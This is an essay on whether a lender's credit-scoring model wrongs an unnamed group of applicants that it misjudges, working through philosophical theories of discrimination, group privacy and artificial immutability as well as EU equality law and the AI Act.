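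There are two main ways to defend the requirement to treat people as individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen says that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that the requirement allows generalisation but calls for respect for people as autonomous individuals, which gives special importance to what they have made of their own lives. Suppose a fire department rejects all women because few of them are strong enough for the work. Even if the generalisation is true and testing every applicant costs money, on Eidelson's account the department wrongs the women because it makes no reasonable effort to find out whether they have trained to become strong enough. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it ruled against the Virginia Military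 Institute, a state college that admitted only men. It held that even an accurate estimate of what suits most women could not justify excluding the women it did not fit.

Both versions support H's complaint. The utility records were in the applications, they were relevant, and the model gave them almost no weight. Eidelson's version adds a reason to care about these records in particular, because paying bills regularly reflects a person's choices more than the age of her phone does. The score of 0.60 is correct for G as a whole, just as the fire department's view of women may be correct on average, but being right about a group doesn't excuse overlooking better evidence about the person. The 104 good borrowers refused by the second lender have a weaker claim, because that lender used all the information it had. On Eidelson's version, they might still ask whether it could reasonably have requested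 another document.

In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly doubts that any version of the idea will explain wrongful stereotyping in general. On every reading she considers, it either misses some cases or gives the wrong reason for them. She does not think the objection should be given up entirely, though, and if we treat H's complaint as one objection among several, it doesn't have to explain every case.

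### Demeaning distinctions

According to the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it marks them as having lower moral status and comes from someone with enough power to make this count. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* retells one of Hellman's examples, from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. South African prisons under apartheid made black prisoners wear shorts and gave the others long trousers. Shorts suited the climate and may have been more comfortable, but the rule was demeaning because shorts were what small boys wore.

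Reinhardt thinks this account suits algorithms well, because a distinction can demean people whether or not anyone intended it and whether or not they notice. An algorithm has no intentions, and most people never learn how it has sorted them. But the account gives little reason to protect G. The lender has the necessary power, yet there is no history of treating people who move house and apply at night as inferior, so refusing them does not mark them as inferior. Hellman has said that a law against people whose surnames begin with A could not reinforce a caste. She allows that unusual categories can demean people in some circumstances, but more of the meaning then has to come from the context.

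CompuCredit's list is a more promising case, since customers of pawnshops and massage parlours already face some contempt. But the company kept its scoring secret, and a hidden distinction may not express anything. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a modified form of Eidelson's theory that includes social meaning and stigma, and accepts that secret profiling may sometimes be morally neutral. Reinhardt's point that victims need not notice is a partial answer, because it applies only when a distinction has a public meaning that a particular victim has missed. That might be true of pawnshops, but membership in G has no public meaning.

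Whether a generalisation is demeaning does not depend on its accuracy. One about a despised group can be demeaning even if it is true, and a false one about G may carry no message.

### Freedom to decide

Sophia Moreau, a philosopher of law, argues that discrimination can wrong people by taking away their deliberative freedom. This is the freedom to decide where to live, what work to do or how to dress without constantly having to treat one of their traits as a drawback. A gay man who must consider how each landlord or employer might react before he makes a decision lacks this freedom, even if nobody refuses him. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, she argues that infringing someone's right to this freedom is a failure to treat that person as an equal.

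The members of G do not know that their phones and recent moves count against them, so these facts do not weigh on their decisions. Oddly, secrecy protects their deliberative freedom. If the model became public, they might hesitate before moving house or wait until morning to apply, and the complaint would be stronger. It would be stronger still if people knew that lenders used such traits but not which ones, because any ordinary choice might then count against them.

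Moreau limits the right where respecting it would unduly set back other people's interests, so accuracy matters. The second lender can say that it would lose money by approving the 240 people it refuses. The first lender has no such excuse for refusing H, since it would probably make money by approving H. Critics reply that people will not have to consider a trait in every decision unless it brings disadvantage in many areas of life, in which case the real problem is the group's low standing in society. This criticism seems fair for G, where the only known disadvantage is one lender's refusal.

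### Unequal social relations

Subordination is another of the wrongs in Moreau's theory. A group is subordinate when its members have less power and authority than others, are censured where others are shown deference, and live among institutions designed for other people's needs. Moreau defines subordination as a relation between socially salient groups, so it does not apply to G, whose members are not spoken to less respectfully because they belong to it.

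A third wrong in Moreau's theory is leaving someone without a basic good, something that a particular person needs in order to be, and be seen as, an equal in her society. Moreau treats this as a separate reason discrimination is wrong. A loan for a television would hardly qualify, but a loan for a car might if the person had no other way to get to work. Some members of G may therefore have a complaint that does not depend on what anyone thinks of the group or on whether the score is accurate. The complaint would be much stronger if all lenders refused the same person. Some critics think that this wrong, too, is really about subordination, because what makes a good basic is its role in a person's social standing.

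Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, focuses on what happens to a society when its inequalities follow visible lines such as race. Employers use race as a sign of skills they cannot observe. People who expect this have less reason to acquire the skills, so the stereotype starts to become true. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then spread each person's losses to family and friends. Eidelson would object even if an all-knowing employer always picked the best candidates, as long as those chosen were disproportionately white and male.

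Eidelson dropped salience from the definition of discrimination but relies on it here to explain a particular kind of damage. That explanation does not fit G, because an employer cannot see who belongs to G, and its members need not live near one another or have friends in common. Eidelson's objection would apply to a perfectly accurate lender that refused mostly black applicants, but not to an inaccurate one that refused G, unless G overlapped heavily with a socially salient group.

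Hellman has a different explanation for why acting on an accurate prediction can be wrong. In her view, a decision-maker who treats an earlier injustice, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim still worse off compounds that injustice. Suppose that one woman in G moved recently because her landlord evicted her illegally. The move lowers her score, and the lender refuses her. Hellman's objection would apply even if recent movers do default more often and nobody else in G had a similar history. Eidelson finds this less plausible than his own objection, which concerns a decision's future effects on society rather than the origins of one person's disadvantage. His objection covers the evicted woman only if she also belongs to a group that other people can recognise.

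## Can a set of strangers be harmed as a group?

The 400 people in group G have never met, and none of them knows that the lender's model gives them all the same score. The lender may harm up to 400 people by refusing them. Some philosophers think it could also wrong G itself, much as a law that bans a church might wrong the church as well as each worshipper. Others think the lender can wrong only the applicants. If G had claims of its own, someone would have to represent it, whereas a regulator could deal with harms to separate people without deciding what G is.

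### Groups, series and aggregates

For the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014), an aggregate is any set of people who share an attribute, such as their eye colour, the make of car they drive or the street they live on. Members of a social group also feel some affinity with one another, usually because they share a way of life or because other people treat them as one kind of person. Young thinks social groups can be oppressed without an oppressor, through rules and habits that nobody questions.

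*Gender as Seriality* describes a kind of collective between the two, which Young calls a series, an idea she took from Jean-Paul Sartre. Sartre's example is a line of people waiting for a bus. They have no common project and may ignore each other, but they are connected by the bus, the timetable and the custom of queuing. If the bus doesn't come, they may start to talk, complain to the company or share a taxi, and then they become a group. Young used the idea to explain how women can be a social collective without sharing an identity or a type of experience. They face many of the same expectations about work, clothes and sexuality, however each woman responds to them.

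Before the lender built its model, G was an aggregate. Now that one rule hinders all its members, it looks more like a series. But unlike people at a bus stop, who can see what they are waiting for, G's members cannot see the rule. It is also a single obstacle, whereas expectations about gender affect most of a woman's life. G would be closer to a series in Young's sense if every lender used the rule, because the rule would then affect where its members could live and what work they could travel to. Even so, a series has no will or voice of its own, so classifying G as one would not settle whether anyone can wrong it.

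### Only people can be harmed

Normative individualism holds that only individual people ultimately matter in ethics. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, divides it into the claims that moral questions matter only because of the lives of real people and that every person matters equally. On this view, the lender's refusal of G consists of 400 individual refusals, and adding a further harm to G would count the same losses twice.

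Lyon accepts the view but argues that we still sometimes need to judge how a group is doing. In some countries, women changed the expected roles of the sexes at home and at work during the twentieth century. This gave new choices to people not yet born, whom nobody at the time could have named. Anyone who assessed the change only by its effects on particular living women would have missed much of its value. Talking about women as a group was a way to include these future people.

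The same reasoning applies to G on a smaller scale. If the lender keeps its rule, next year it will refuse people who apply at night, have old phones and moved recently, whoever they turn out to be. So "the rule harms G" is useful shorthand for "the rule harms whoever falls under it".

The shorthand does not work for every set of people who do badly. Lyon imagines a society in which people with surnames from A to M earn more than people with surnames from N to Z, purely by coincidence. Many people in the second set may be poor, and their poverty may be unjust, but knowing their initials does not help identify what should change. G is different because a single rule produces all the refusals, and the lender could change it. That makes G worth studying, but does not give it interests beyond those of its present and future members.

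### Privacy for a group that does not know it exists

The most developed case for giving algorithmic groups claims of their own comes from the debate on privacy. Floridi (2014), in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, compares people to sardines. Fishermen are after the shoal, not any particular sardine, so saving the sardine requires protecting the shoal. Data protection law mostly concerns information about identifiable people, but a company can remove every name from its records, still learn how people with certain habits tend to behave, and act on that knowledge.

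*Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information* (Asgarinia, 2024) gives an example of the danger. Researchers run a clustering program on more than 60,000 anonymous purchase records and find a group with distinctive shopping habits, 88% of whose members appear to be gay. A government hostile to gay people then denies jobs and education to everyone who shops that way. It can do this without identifying anyone in the original records, and about 12% of the people it punishes would not be gay.

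Defenders of group privacy add that members of such a group affect one another without meaning to. When one borrower defaults, a model may raise its estimate of the risk for everyone with similar data, including people who have not applied yet. The resulting profile describes all of them without belonging to any one of them. Some defenders conclude that the group has its own interest in how companies describe it. They accept that the group cannot know about this interest or act on it, but argue that something can deserve moral concern without being able to act for itself.

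It is less clear what such a right would require. The strongest version would give a veto over profiling, a more moderate one would let people inspect the profiles that apply to them, and a weak one would only encourage companies to explain what they do. G cannot assert any of these claims itself, so someone would have to act for it. One model is the class action, in which a plaintiff sues on behalf of, for example, everyone who bought a car with faulty seat belts. The buyers were strangers until the lawsuit grouped them. But they know which car they bought, while a lawyer for G would first have to discover that G existed. A class action also compensates the buyers for their losses, which fits the individualist view just as well.

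Critics of group privacy distinguish two meanings of the term. The first is confidentiality among people who know each other, such as friends at a bachelor party or a football team in a huddle. Philosophers have nicknamed this "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas" privacy. A team might reasonably hold a right to it as a group, because a team can keep secrets and decide whom to tell. The second is inferential privacy, which protects people from conclusions others could draw about them from available data. Algorithmic groups mostly need this second kind, but an absolute right to it would be hard to defend, because smokers could have used it to block the research that linked smoking to cancer.

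A further difficulty in the lending example is that the members of G have conflicting interests in what the lender infers. The people in H would get loans if the lender inferred more and scored them more accurately. The other 240 would score lower, but at a threshold of 0.70 the lender refuses them either way. If the threshold were 0.55, the crude score of 0.60 would get all 400 people a loan, and the 240 would lose theirs if the scores became more accurate. A representative of G would have to choose between its members, with nothing about G itself to base the choice on.

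Asgarinia argues more generally that algorithmic groups cannot hold a right to privacy. Philosophers have understood group rights in two ways. Members may hold a right jointly, as the speakers of a minority language might hold a right to use it in public. In that case, Asgarinia says, each person must have an interest that comes from being a member, and so must know that they are a member. Alternatively, the group itself may hold the right, as a trade union does, but it must then remain the same group when its members change. G has no such continuity, because someone who buys a new phone drops out of it, and an update to the model could redraw its boundary.

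The argument about continuity is convincing, but the one about awareness is weaker. People who don't know their well is contaminated can't demand that it be cleaned, but they still share an interest in having it cleaned. However, each of them has that interest as an individual who drinks the water, so the example offers little support for a separate group interest.

*The group right to mutual privacy* avoids some of these problems by starting from everyone's shared interests, including a common vulnerability to algorithmic grouping. It treats privacy as a public good that people can protect only together. People can share these interests without knowing which groups an algorithm has put them in. But the right no longer belongs to G, and it leaves open what the lender owes to G's members in particular.

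Asgarinia would replace the group right with a duty. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special obligations to people who are particularly vulnerable to our actions, and Asgarinia extends this to the analysts who create algorithmic groups. They should consider who might use a pattern to cause harm and restrict access to it, for example by encrypting the model. That could help against the hostile government, which gets its information from someone else. It would not protect G, because the lender built the model and uses it itself. Goodin's principle could still apply to the lender's decisions, whether or not the applicants formed a group.

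### Looking for systematic disadvantage

Philosophers who don't require a group to be socially salient can still ask whether it is systematically disadvantaged, meaning that the same people do worse across many decisions or institutions. On one view, such disadvantage is enough to call the treatment discrimination, even if the trait behind it means nothing to anyone. One lender refusing G would then not count, but most lenders refusing it over a long period could.

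On the same view, we do not yet know whether any algorithmic group is in this position, which makes such groups hard to protect. Finding out would be difficult. Suppose an investigator checks the refusal rate of each of the 59,049 groups that ten yes-or-no features can describe. By the common 5% standard of statistical significance, about 2,950 would seem disadvantaged even if chance explained every difference. The investigator also cannot define a group afterwards as the people the lenders refused, because every imperfect model would then disadvantage some group, namely the people it gets wrong. The hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied come closest to the missing evidence, but they do not show whether the people who failed everywhere had anything in common.

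The proposed alternative is to stop algorithms from disproportionately disadvantaging particular individuals, without first identifying their groups. This has an advantage besides convenience, because a group can fare differently from its members. Suppose every lender refuses G for ten years, but "recent move" means a move in the past six months. G is disadvantaged for the whole decade, while a person who moves once belongs to it for only six months. Conversely, Wachter's job applicant, who loses out for a different reason each day, could be rejected everywhere even if no group they belong to is.

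The individual approach has its own drawbacks. Somebody would have to link one person's applications across many lenders, which raises a privacy problem. A person may also be refused often because they are a bad risk. And once an investigator has found people with too many refusals, learning what those people have in common may be the quickest way to find the faulty rule.

A person can often object to how she was treated without referring to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joel Feinberg's distinction between what a person is due in comparison with others and what she is due regardless of how others fare. A member of H could object that the lender gave a higher score to a daytime applicant with the same 85% chance of repaying. She could also object that her score is wrong, and it would be wrong even if she were the only applicant.

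### When nobody else will lend

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that someone can complain that a lender's decision was arbitrary if the lender used a method that the evidence shows to be worse for its own aims than another it could adopt. "Arbitrary" here means unreasonable rather than unconstrained, since an algorithm follows rules. They judge reasonableness by the lender's aims because a lender does not normally have to decide for the good of society or of the applicant. If it did, the wrong would be neglecting that duty rather than deciding arbitrarily. One mistaken refusal is not enough to show arbitrariness, because every method makes mistakes.

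By this standard, refusing H is arbitrary if the lender had evidence that using the utility records would earn it more money. But Creel and Hellman think that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. To show that she was wronged, the applicant would have to say that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would. They make exceptions for broken promises and for contexts such as criminal justice, and they agree that refusing someone because of race is wrong, though not because it is arbitrary.

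A member of H can instead demand to be treated as an individual, which rests on her own interests rather than the lender's. Creel and Hellman's argument does not refute this demand, because they accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter.

Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned about the spread of arbitrary rules. Suppose that the few graduates of Williams College in a set of training data all happened to default on their loans. A model might learn from this coincidence to refuse Williams graduates. They can go elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but they may find no one who will lend to them if every lender uses it, or if lenders train different models on the same data. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting people out of a large part of an important area of life requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even benefit the lenders.

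Creel and Hellman do not argue at length that such exclusion is wrong, but they point out that philosophers could object to it for many reasons, such as the loss of personal freedom or the creation of a social hierarchy. How serious the exclusion is depends on how many lenders take part and how much the loans matter. The victims do not have to share a protected attribute, or anything else. Creel and Hellman want to protect even a single person whom every algorithm misjudges. They call this person the "algorithmic Job", after the biblical figure who suffers one misfortune after another.

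Applied to the lending example, the main views come out as follows.

| View | One lender refuses G | Every lender refuses G |
|---|---|---|
| Groups have a right to privacy | G may have a claim against the lender | G may have a claim against each lender |
| Duty to protect the vulnerable | Weak if members can easily borrow elsewhere | Much stronger |
| Discrimination as systematic disadvantage | No discrimination | Discrimination, if the pattern lasts |
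| Creel and Hellman | No wrong, even if the refusal is arbitrary | Wrong unless the lenders can justify it |
| Treating people as individuals | H has a complaint | H has the same complaint against each lender |

When every lender refuses G, the lenders have no good justification for refusing the 136 people in H who would have repaid, because a better model would have approved them at a profit. They have a partial justification for refusing the 104 good borrowers in the rest of G, because they cannot tell these borrowers apart from the defaulters and the refusals therefore serve their aims. But Creel and Hellman say that a lender's own advantage may not justify exclusion on this scale. Their argument therefore protects some people whom a perfectly rational lender would turn away.

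It is less clear whom those people should blame. If a single refusal wrongs nobody, each lender can say that its refusal would have been acceptable on its own. Creel and Hellman therefore want to change the system. They would like governments to stop one company's algorithm from dominating a market, and they recommend that firms choose at random among models that perform about equally well.

In one example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice, so each makes one mistake. If five employers use the first model, Juan is rejected five times. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all five reject him falls to 1 in 32. The employers make as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes are probably split between Juan and Alice.

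Choosing at random works here because the two models give different results for Juan. If every available model gives the utility records too little weight, they will all score H at about 0.60, and a random choice among them will not get anyone in H a loan. Creel and Hellman themselves warn that models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. To help H, somebody has to find the error and correct it.

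## Artificial immutability and the protection the law gives

A member of G who wanted to sue the lender would have to name the ground on which it discriminated against her. But no statute's list of grounds includes applying for a loan at night, on an old phone, soon after moving. Whether a court could recognise the ground anyway depends on how the legislature wrote the list.

### Closed lists and open lists

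The EU's main equality directives have closed lists of protected characteristics, which judges cannot extend. Together they cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but several of these are protected only at work. Someone refused a loan can rely on these directives only if the case concerns sex or ethnicity.

Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, said that his municipality had dismissed him because he was obese. In 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination against obese workers. Kaltoft could succeed only if his obesity amounted to a disability, a question the court left to Danish judges. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled against David Parris, a gay lecturer in Dublin. His pension scheme would pay a pension to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or registered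 before he turned 60, and Irish law did not recognise same-sex partnerships until after that birthday. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and it refused to create a category that combined the two.

Wachter concludes that because the court would not add obesity to the list, it is unlikely to add dog owners or video gamers, let alone groups that nobody can describe. The Parris ruling is especially discouraging for G, which is defined only by a combination of features, none of them on the list. G's members would be better off if the rule fell mainly on an ethnic minority, even if some of them did not belong to that minority. In 2015, for example, the court let a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma complain about electricity meters that a company had hung out of reach throughout a mainly Roma district.

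Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists sex, race, religion, property and several other grounds, and leaves the list open by adding "other status". Clift, a British prisoner serving 18 years, relied on these words to challenge a rule that let a minister overrule the parole board for prisoners with fixed terms of 15 years or more, but not for those with shorter terms or life sentences. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the length of a sentence can be a status, although nobody is born with one. The government had argued that a status must exist independently of the treatment complained of, but the court found no clear support for this in its earlier cases. This finding is promising for unnamed groups, which may exist only because a model treats their members alike.

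However, Article 14 binds states rather than private lenders, and it applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also has an open list of protected grounds, but it mainly binds EU institutions and, when they apply EU law, member states. Kaltoft could not rely on it because his complaint about obesity fell outside EU law.

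Lending has since become a partial exception. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids credit conditions that discriminate on any ground referred to in the Charter's article on discrimination. That article bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, so a lawyer for G could argue that the open list now covers private lenders. The lender would reply that the directive allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

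That reply shows the drawback of an open list. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare legal systems by the exemptions they allow as well as by the grounds they list. A legislature can be strict when the list is short and closed. For example, an employer who openly refuses to hire women cannot usually defend this by showing that it saves money. If the list includes every trait, the law has to accept many more justifications, or it would forbid credit scoring altogether. An open list would probably let G's members have their case heard, but the lender would respond that 40% of them default.

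### Four tests for a protected ground

Legislators sometimes add protected grounds. Quebec, for example, bans discrimination based on "social condition", which includes poverty. Wachter therefore asks what usually makes a group worth protecting and draws four tests from European and North American scholarship.

One basis for protecting a group is immutability, the idea that nobody should lose out because of something they cannot change. The law has never followed it strictly. It allows a minimum working age, although children cannot change their age. It also protects religion, which people can change, because they should not have to. Scholars therefore often extend the idea to cover fundamental choices as well as unchangeable traits. Owning an old phone is neither, since the owner can replace it and few people would feel that they had given up part of themselves.

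Another test is whether the trait is irrelevant to the decision. This test already works badly for human decisions, since an employer who avoids hiring young women to save on maternity leave has a relevant reason and still breaks the law. Wachter thinks it becomes useless with predictive models, because they search for correlations that would not occur to a person. If people who like the colour green repay their loans more often, liking green becomes relevant to lending, and a law that allowed decisions based on relevant traits would allow decisions based on any correlation a model found.

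The third test is a history of oppression. Some scholars would relax it to include people who face new forms of stigma, such as those with tattoos, or anyone whose disadvantage is lasting, substantial and spread over several areas of life. Wachter accepts that dog owners could qualify one day. But many algorithmic groups last only a short time, and people do not carry their membership from the bank to the workplace as they do their sex or skin colour. It is also unclear how a trait could carry a stigma if no one knows about it, including the person who has it.

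The last test is social salience, which many philosophers require before they call something discrimination. Wachter finds that most legal scholars also require it in some form, and algorithmic groups rarely have it.

G's members therefore cannot win protection just by pointing out how much they resemble people who already have it. This does not prove that the law should ignore groups like G, since some familiar protected grounds fail at least one of the tests.

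### From lost opportunities to lost control

Wachter argues that the main accounts of why discrimination is wrong all involve an assumption of superiority, but a lender that only wants accurate scores doesn't necessarily look down on people with old phones. Many scholars also think the law should close gaps between groups, such as the gap between women's and men's pay, but G has no obvious counterpart to compare it with.

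Wachter's own argument starts from what people lose. Scholars disagree about whether discrimination law serves equality, liberty or dignity, but most want people to have access to education, work, housing, healthcare and credit, and to be able to plan their lives. Being refused a loan because of a correlation can disrupt someone's plans as much as being refused because of prejudice, so Wachter concludes that the harm is the same and only its cause is new.

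This is the decisive step, and it is not enough by itself. An applicant who is certain to default also loses the loan, and few people would say that the lender has discriminated against her. Wachter needs to say how the lender should have decided, and she proposes that the criteria for important decisions should be

- stable, so that people can plan around them
- transparent
- empirically coherent, meaning that they have a proven or at least an intuitive link to the decision
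- normatively and ethically acceptable, which includes complying with discrimination law

School grades are a reasonable example. They reflect social bias, but pupils know that universities look at them, they are clearly connected to academic work, and a pupil can decide to study harder. Wachter thinks AI systems make these standards practically impossible to meet because of artificial immutability, a lack of control that she traces to five sources. G's actual situation illustrates only one of these, opacity, so the other examples in the table are variations on that situation.

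| Source | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Information about the data, the criteria or the purpose of the system | Applicants do not know that the lender considers their phones |
| Vagueness | Information precise enough to act on | The lender says that "device data" matters, but not which devices are bad or how much they count |
| Instability | A rule that lasts long enough to plan around | An applicant buys a recommended phone, and the next update marks it down |
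| Involuntariness and invisibility | Control over, or awareness of, what the system records | The lender measures tiny movements of the applicant's hand on the mouse |
| Lack of a social concept | A word or idea that gives the group meaning | The model finds a cluster of hand movements that nobody can describe |

Disclosure would not help much in the last two cases. Wachter observes that people who learn that software is tracking their eyes do not gain control over how their eyes move. Disclosure would help G more, because its members could wait until morning to apply. But if many of them did, the hour would stop predicting default, and the lender would have a reason to replace it with something harder to change. A company that wants accurate predictions may therefore prefer the characteristics that applicants can control least.

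### Does the theory condemn every opaque rule?

In one passage Wachter writes that decision criteria should depend solely on characteristics within a person's control. Read literally, this would rule out many decision criteria, including those of a model that a hospital uses to decide from scans which patients need surgery first. Patients cannot control the pixels, they have no word for the pattern the model detects, and a software update may change the result. Most of them would still want the most accurate model, because they care more about getting the right treatment than about influencing their place in the queue.

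But Wachter allows exceptions and later takes a milder position. Artificial immutability shows only that people lack control, and whether a particular use is justified depends on the context. Universities may select for intelligence, for example, and basketball teams for height. On this reading, an opaque rule is suspect in the same way as a rule about age, and the company has to defend it. This version is more plausible, but much still depends on the standard used to judge the company's defence.

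The requirement of an intuitive link is one such standard, but not a very safe one. Many employers found it intuitive that young women would soon leave their jobs. A strange correlation may be more reliable than a familiar assumption. For example, customers of the German furniture shop who mistyped their email addresses did default more often. Wachter's alternative, a causal or empirically proven relationship, is better, but she does not say how strong the proof must be.

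The theory also applies to more than AI. A bank manager's instinctive decisions are opaque, vague and unstable, and she may not know which of an applicant's involuntary gestures gave her a bad impression. CompuCredit's list of suspect businesses was simple enough for anyone to understand, but its customers could not adapt to it because the company kept it secret. Wachter can accept these cases because her argument does not require a computer. Still, they weaken the claim that AI has created a new kind of immutability, although automated systems can extend an old kind to many more decisions.

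### The group or the person

Each person has or lacks control individually. The lender's other 9,600 applicants know no more about the model than G's members do, and most of those approved could not say why they were. If the wrong is a loss of control, the lender wrongs all 10,000 applicants, though the approved ones have less reason to complain. A person would have the same objection whether the model misjudged them alone or along with 159 others.

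Brand (2022) reads Wachter in roughly this way in *AI and anti-discrimination law*, a response to one of her talks. He contrasts an egalitarian approach, based on comparing how people fare, with a liberal one, based on whether a decision respected each person's rights, and he thinks Wachter favours the second. Mélanie Gornet, who contributed to the same commentary, shares Thomsen's worry that a company can achieve equality by treating everyone badly. An individual standard avoids this problem, and G's members don't have to find a group that does better. The phrase "protecting algorithmic groups" in Wachter's subtitle therefore describes her theory only loosely, since the theory mostly protects each person's ability to plan.

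A rule can also give applicants some control and still be inaccurate. Suppose the lender publishes its rule and promises to keep it for five years. Applicants can plan, and those who can afford a new phone may get a loan, but the model still misjudges anyone in H who keeps the old phone. H has a better argument if it applies Wachter's criteria to the evidence that the lender neglected. Bill payments are within most people's control, have an obvious link to repaying a loan and remain meaningful from year to year.

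### Emergent discrimination

Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, want to keep using the language of discrimination for new groups. They use "emergent discrimination" to mean disadvantage that results from complex combinations of data, even if none of the data relates to a protected attribute. For example, a system might systematically disadvantage people who share a certain browsing history, make of computer and taste in bands.

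The idea comes partly from research on intersectional discrimination, in which a combination such as being Black and a woman brings disadvantages that neither trait explains alone. Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term, showed that such cases are hard to prove statistically because the groups are small or the data is missing. Emergent groups can be far smaller and more specific. Intersectional theory also starts from identities that people already recognise as targets of discrimination, whereas the characteristics that define an emergent group may look harmless.

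Mann and Matzner argue that people can have grounds for complaint even when the model that rejects them is right, because discrimination law has never been only about errors. Sometimes we should not act on a difference even if it is real. They imagine an airport system that keeps selecting the same kind of traveller for extra checks. These people lose time, and they also become suspects whenever they travel, a change in their social position that better accuracy would not necessarily undo.

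Emergent discrimination can therefore include people whom accurate scores would not help, such as the 240 in G who are not in H. It is hard to decide when the term applies, because every predictive model treats people differently. Mann and Matzner recommend looking at power and at who becomes excluded without anyone noticing. This approach works better for border control than for a single lender whose rejected applicants might borrow from another. Their practical proposal is to rely on broad provisions such as Article 14's "other status" and let anyone challenge an algorithmic decision, whatever group they belong to.

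### Conditions for a new ground

An open list still needs a principle for choosing what to add. In *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, Foran (2022) argues that a trait qualifies if it meets three conditions. It must be a personal characteristic, which can be as mundane as owning a particular make of car. It must be morally irrelevant in general, so that it should not affect how well someone's life goes. And it must be socially salient, in the sense that it is connected with widespread attitudes that treat some people as inferior. This third condition depends on context. In Foran's example, support for a football team usually needs no protection, but may need it in Glasgow.

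G meets the first condition and probably the second. It fails the third, because hardly anyone despises people who apply for loans at night. Foran would reach the same result even if every lender refused them for years, because in his account prevailing attitudes matter more than the size of the disadvantage. He rejects other scholars' requirement that a protected ground involve a group at a lasting disadvantage, because the law also protects men and white people.

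Foran also challenges immutability itself, on which Wachter builds. A strict immutability test would leave out religion, so some American courts have redefined immutability to include traits that people should not have to change. Foran thinks this merely restates the conclusion that the trait deserves protection. Wachter can answer that she uses immutability only to show a loss of control, not to settle whether the treatment is wrong. That answer works, but it confirms that artificial immutability alone cannot establish a new protected ground.

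Genetic features are a problem for Foran, as for other defenders of social salience, because the Charter names them as a ground, so legislators evidently can act before contempt develops. Foran could call this a different kind of protection. He also does not claim that everything outside his three conditions is harmless. He notes that turning someone away because of their hair colour can be a serious harm, and that judges can strike down arbitrary decisions by public authorities without finding a protected ground. If G's lender were a government agency, G's members might therefore have a case that they lack against a private bank.

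### A right to reasonable inferences

To decide which uses of artificially immutable traits are justified, Wachter turns to a right that she developed with her colleague Brent Mittelstadt. Before a company makes important decisions about people from inferences, it would have to show

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this type of decision
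3. that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Brand uses an example to show that these requirements are distinct. A lender may accurately explain that it refused someone because of her web browser, but the browser may still not be a valid reason.

The right doesn't depend on a list of groups, so it suits G well. But the third requirement doesn't specify for whom the method must be reliable. The lender's score would meet that requirement if it were tested on G as a whole, but not if it were tested on H.

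Mann and Matzner criticise the right because it does not specifically deal with unequal treatment. A company could draw a reasonable inference and still use it in a way that excludes the same people. They also doubt that the right belongs in data protection law, where the proposal originated, because a company can avoid many of that law's restrictions by building its profiles from anonymous records.

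The consumer credit directive already has something similar for loans. Lenders must assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not use social networks as a source. Utility bills fit that description easily, but the hour at which someone applies does not. A member of G might do better to complain that the lender used the wrong kind of evidence than to argue that people like her are a protected group.

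### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, both of individuals and of "groups of persons". The ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time according to their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The wording does not require a group to have a name, a protected attribute or any awareness that it exists, so the ban can cover the scoring of an unnamed group.

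G's lender probably does not break the ban, however. The Act separately classifies systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, which means companies may use them under certain conditions, so its drafters cannot have intended to ban credit scoring in general. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, also place ordinary credit scoring outside the ban if it uses relevant financial information. The lender records the phone and the hour when someone applies for a loan, so it uses the data in the same context in which it collected them. A lender that refused people because their Facebook friends had defaulted, another of Wachter's examples, would be at more risk of breaking the ban. G's members could still argue that refusing a loan is out of proportion to applying at night. The lender would answer that it is responding to the risk of default, an argument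 that is more convincing for the rest of G than for H.

The duties for high-risk systems are more likely to matter. Developers must use data that is sufficiently representative of the people the system will score, and must document its accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. Before using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also identify the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

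The Act does not say which groups a developer must examine. A company could report its accuracy for men, women and several age bands, find no problem, and never discover that its model is wrong about people with old phones and long records of paid bills.

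## Multicalibration: the definition and the correction procedure

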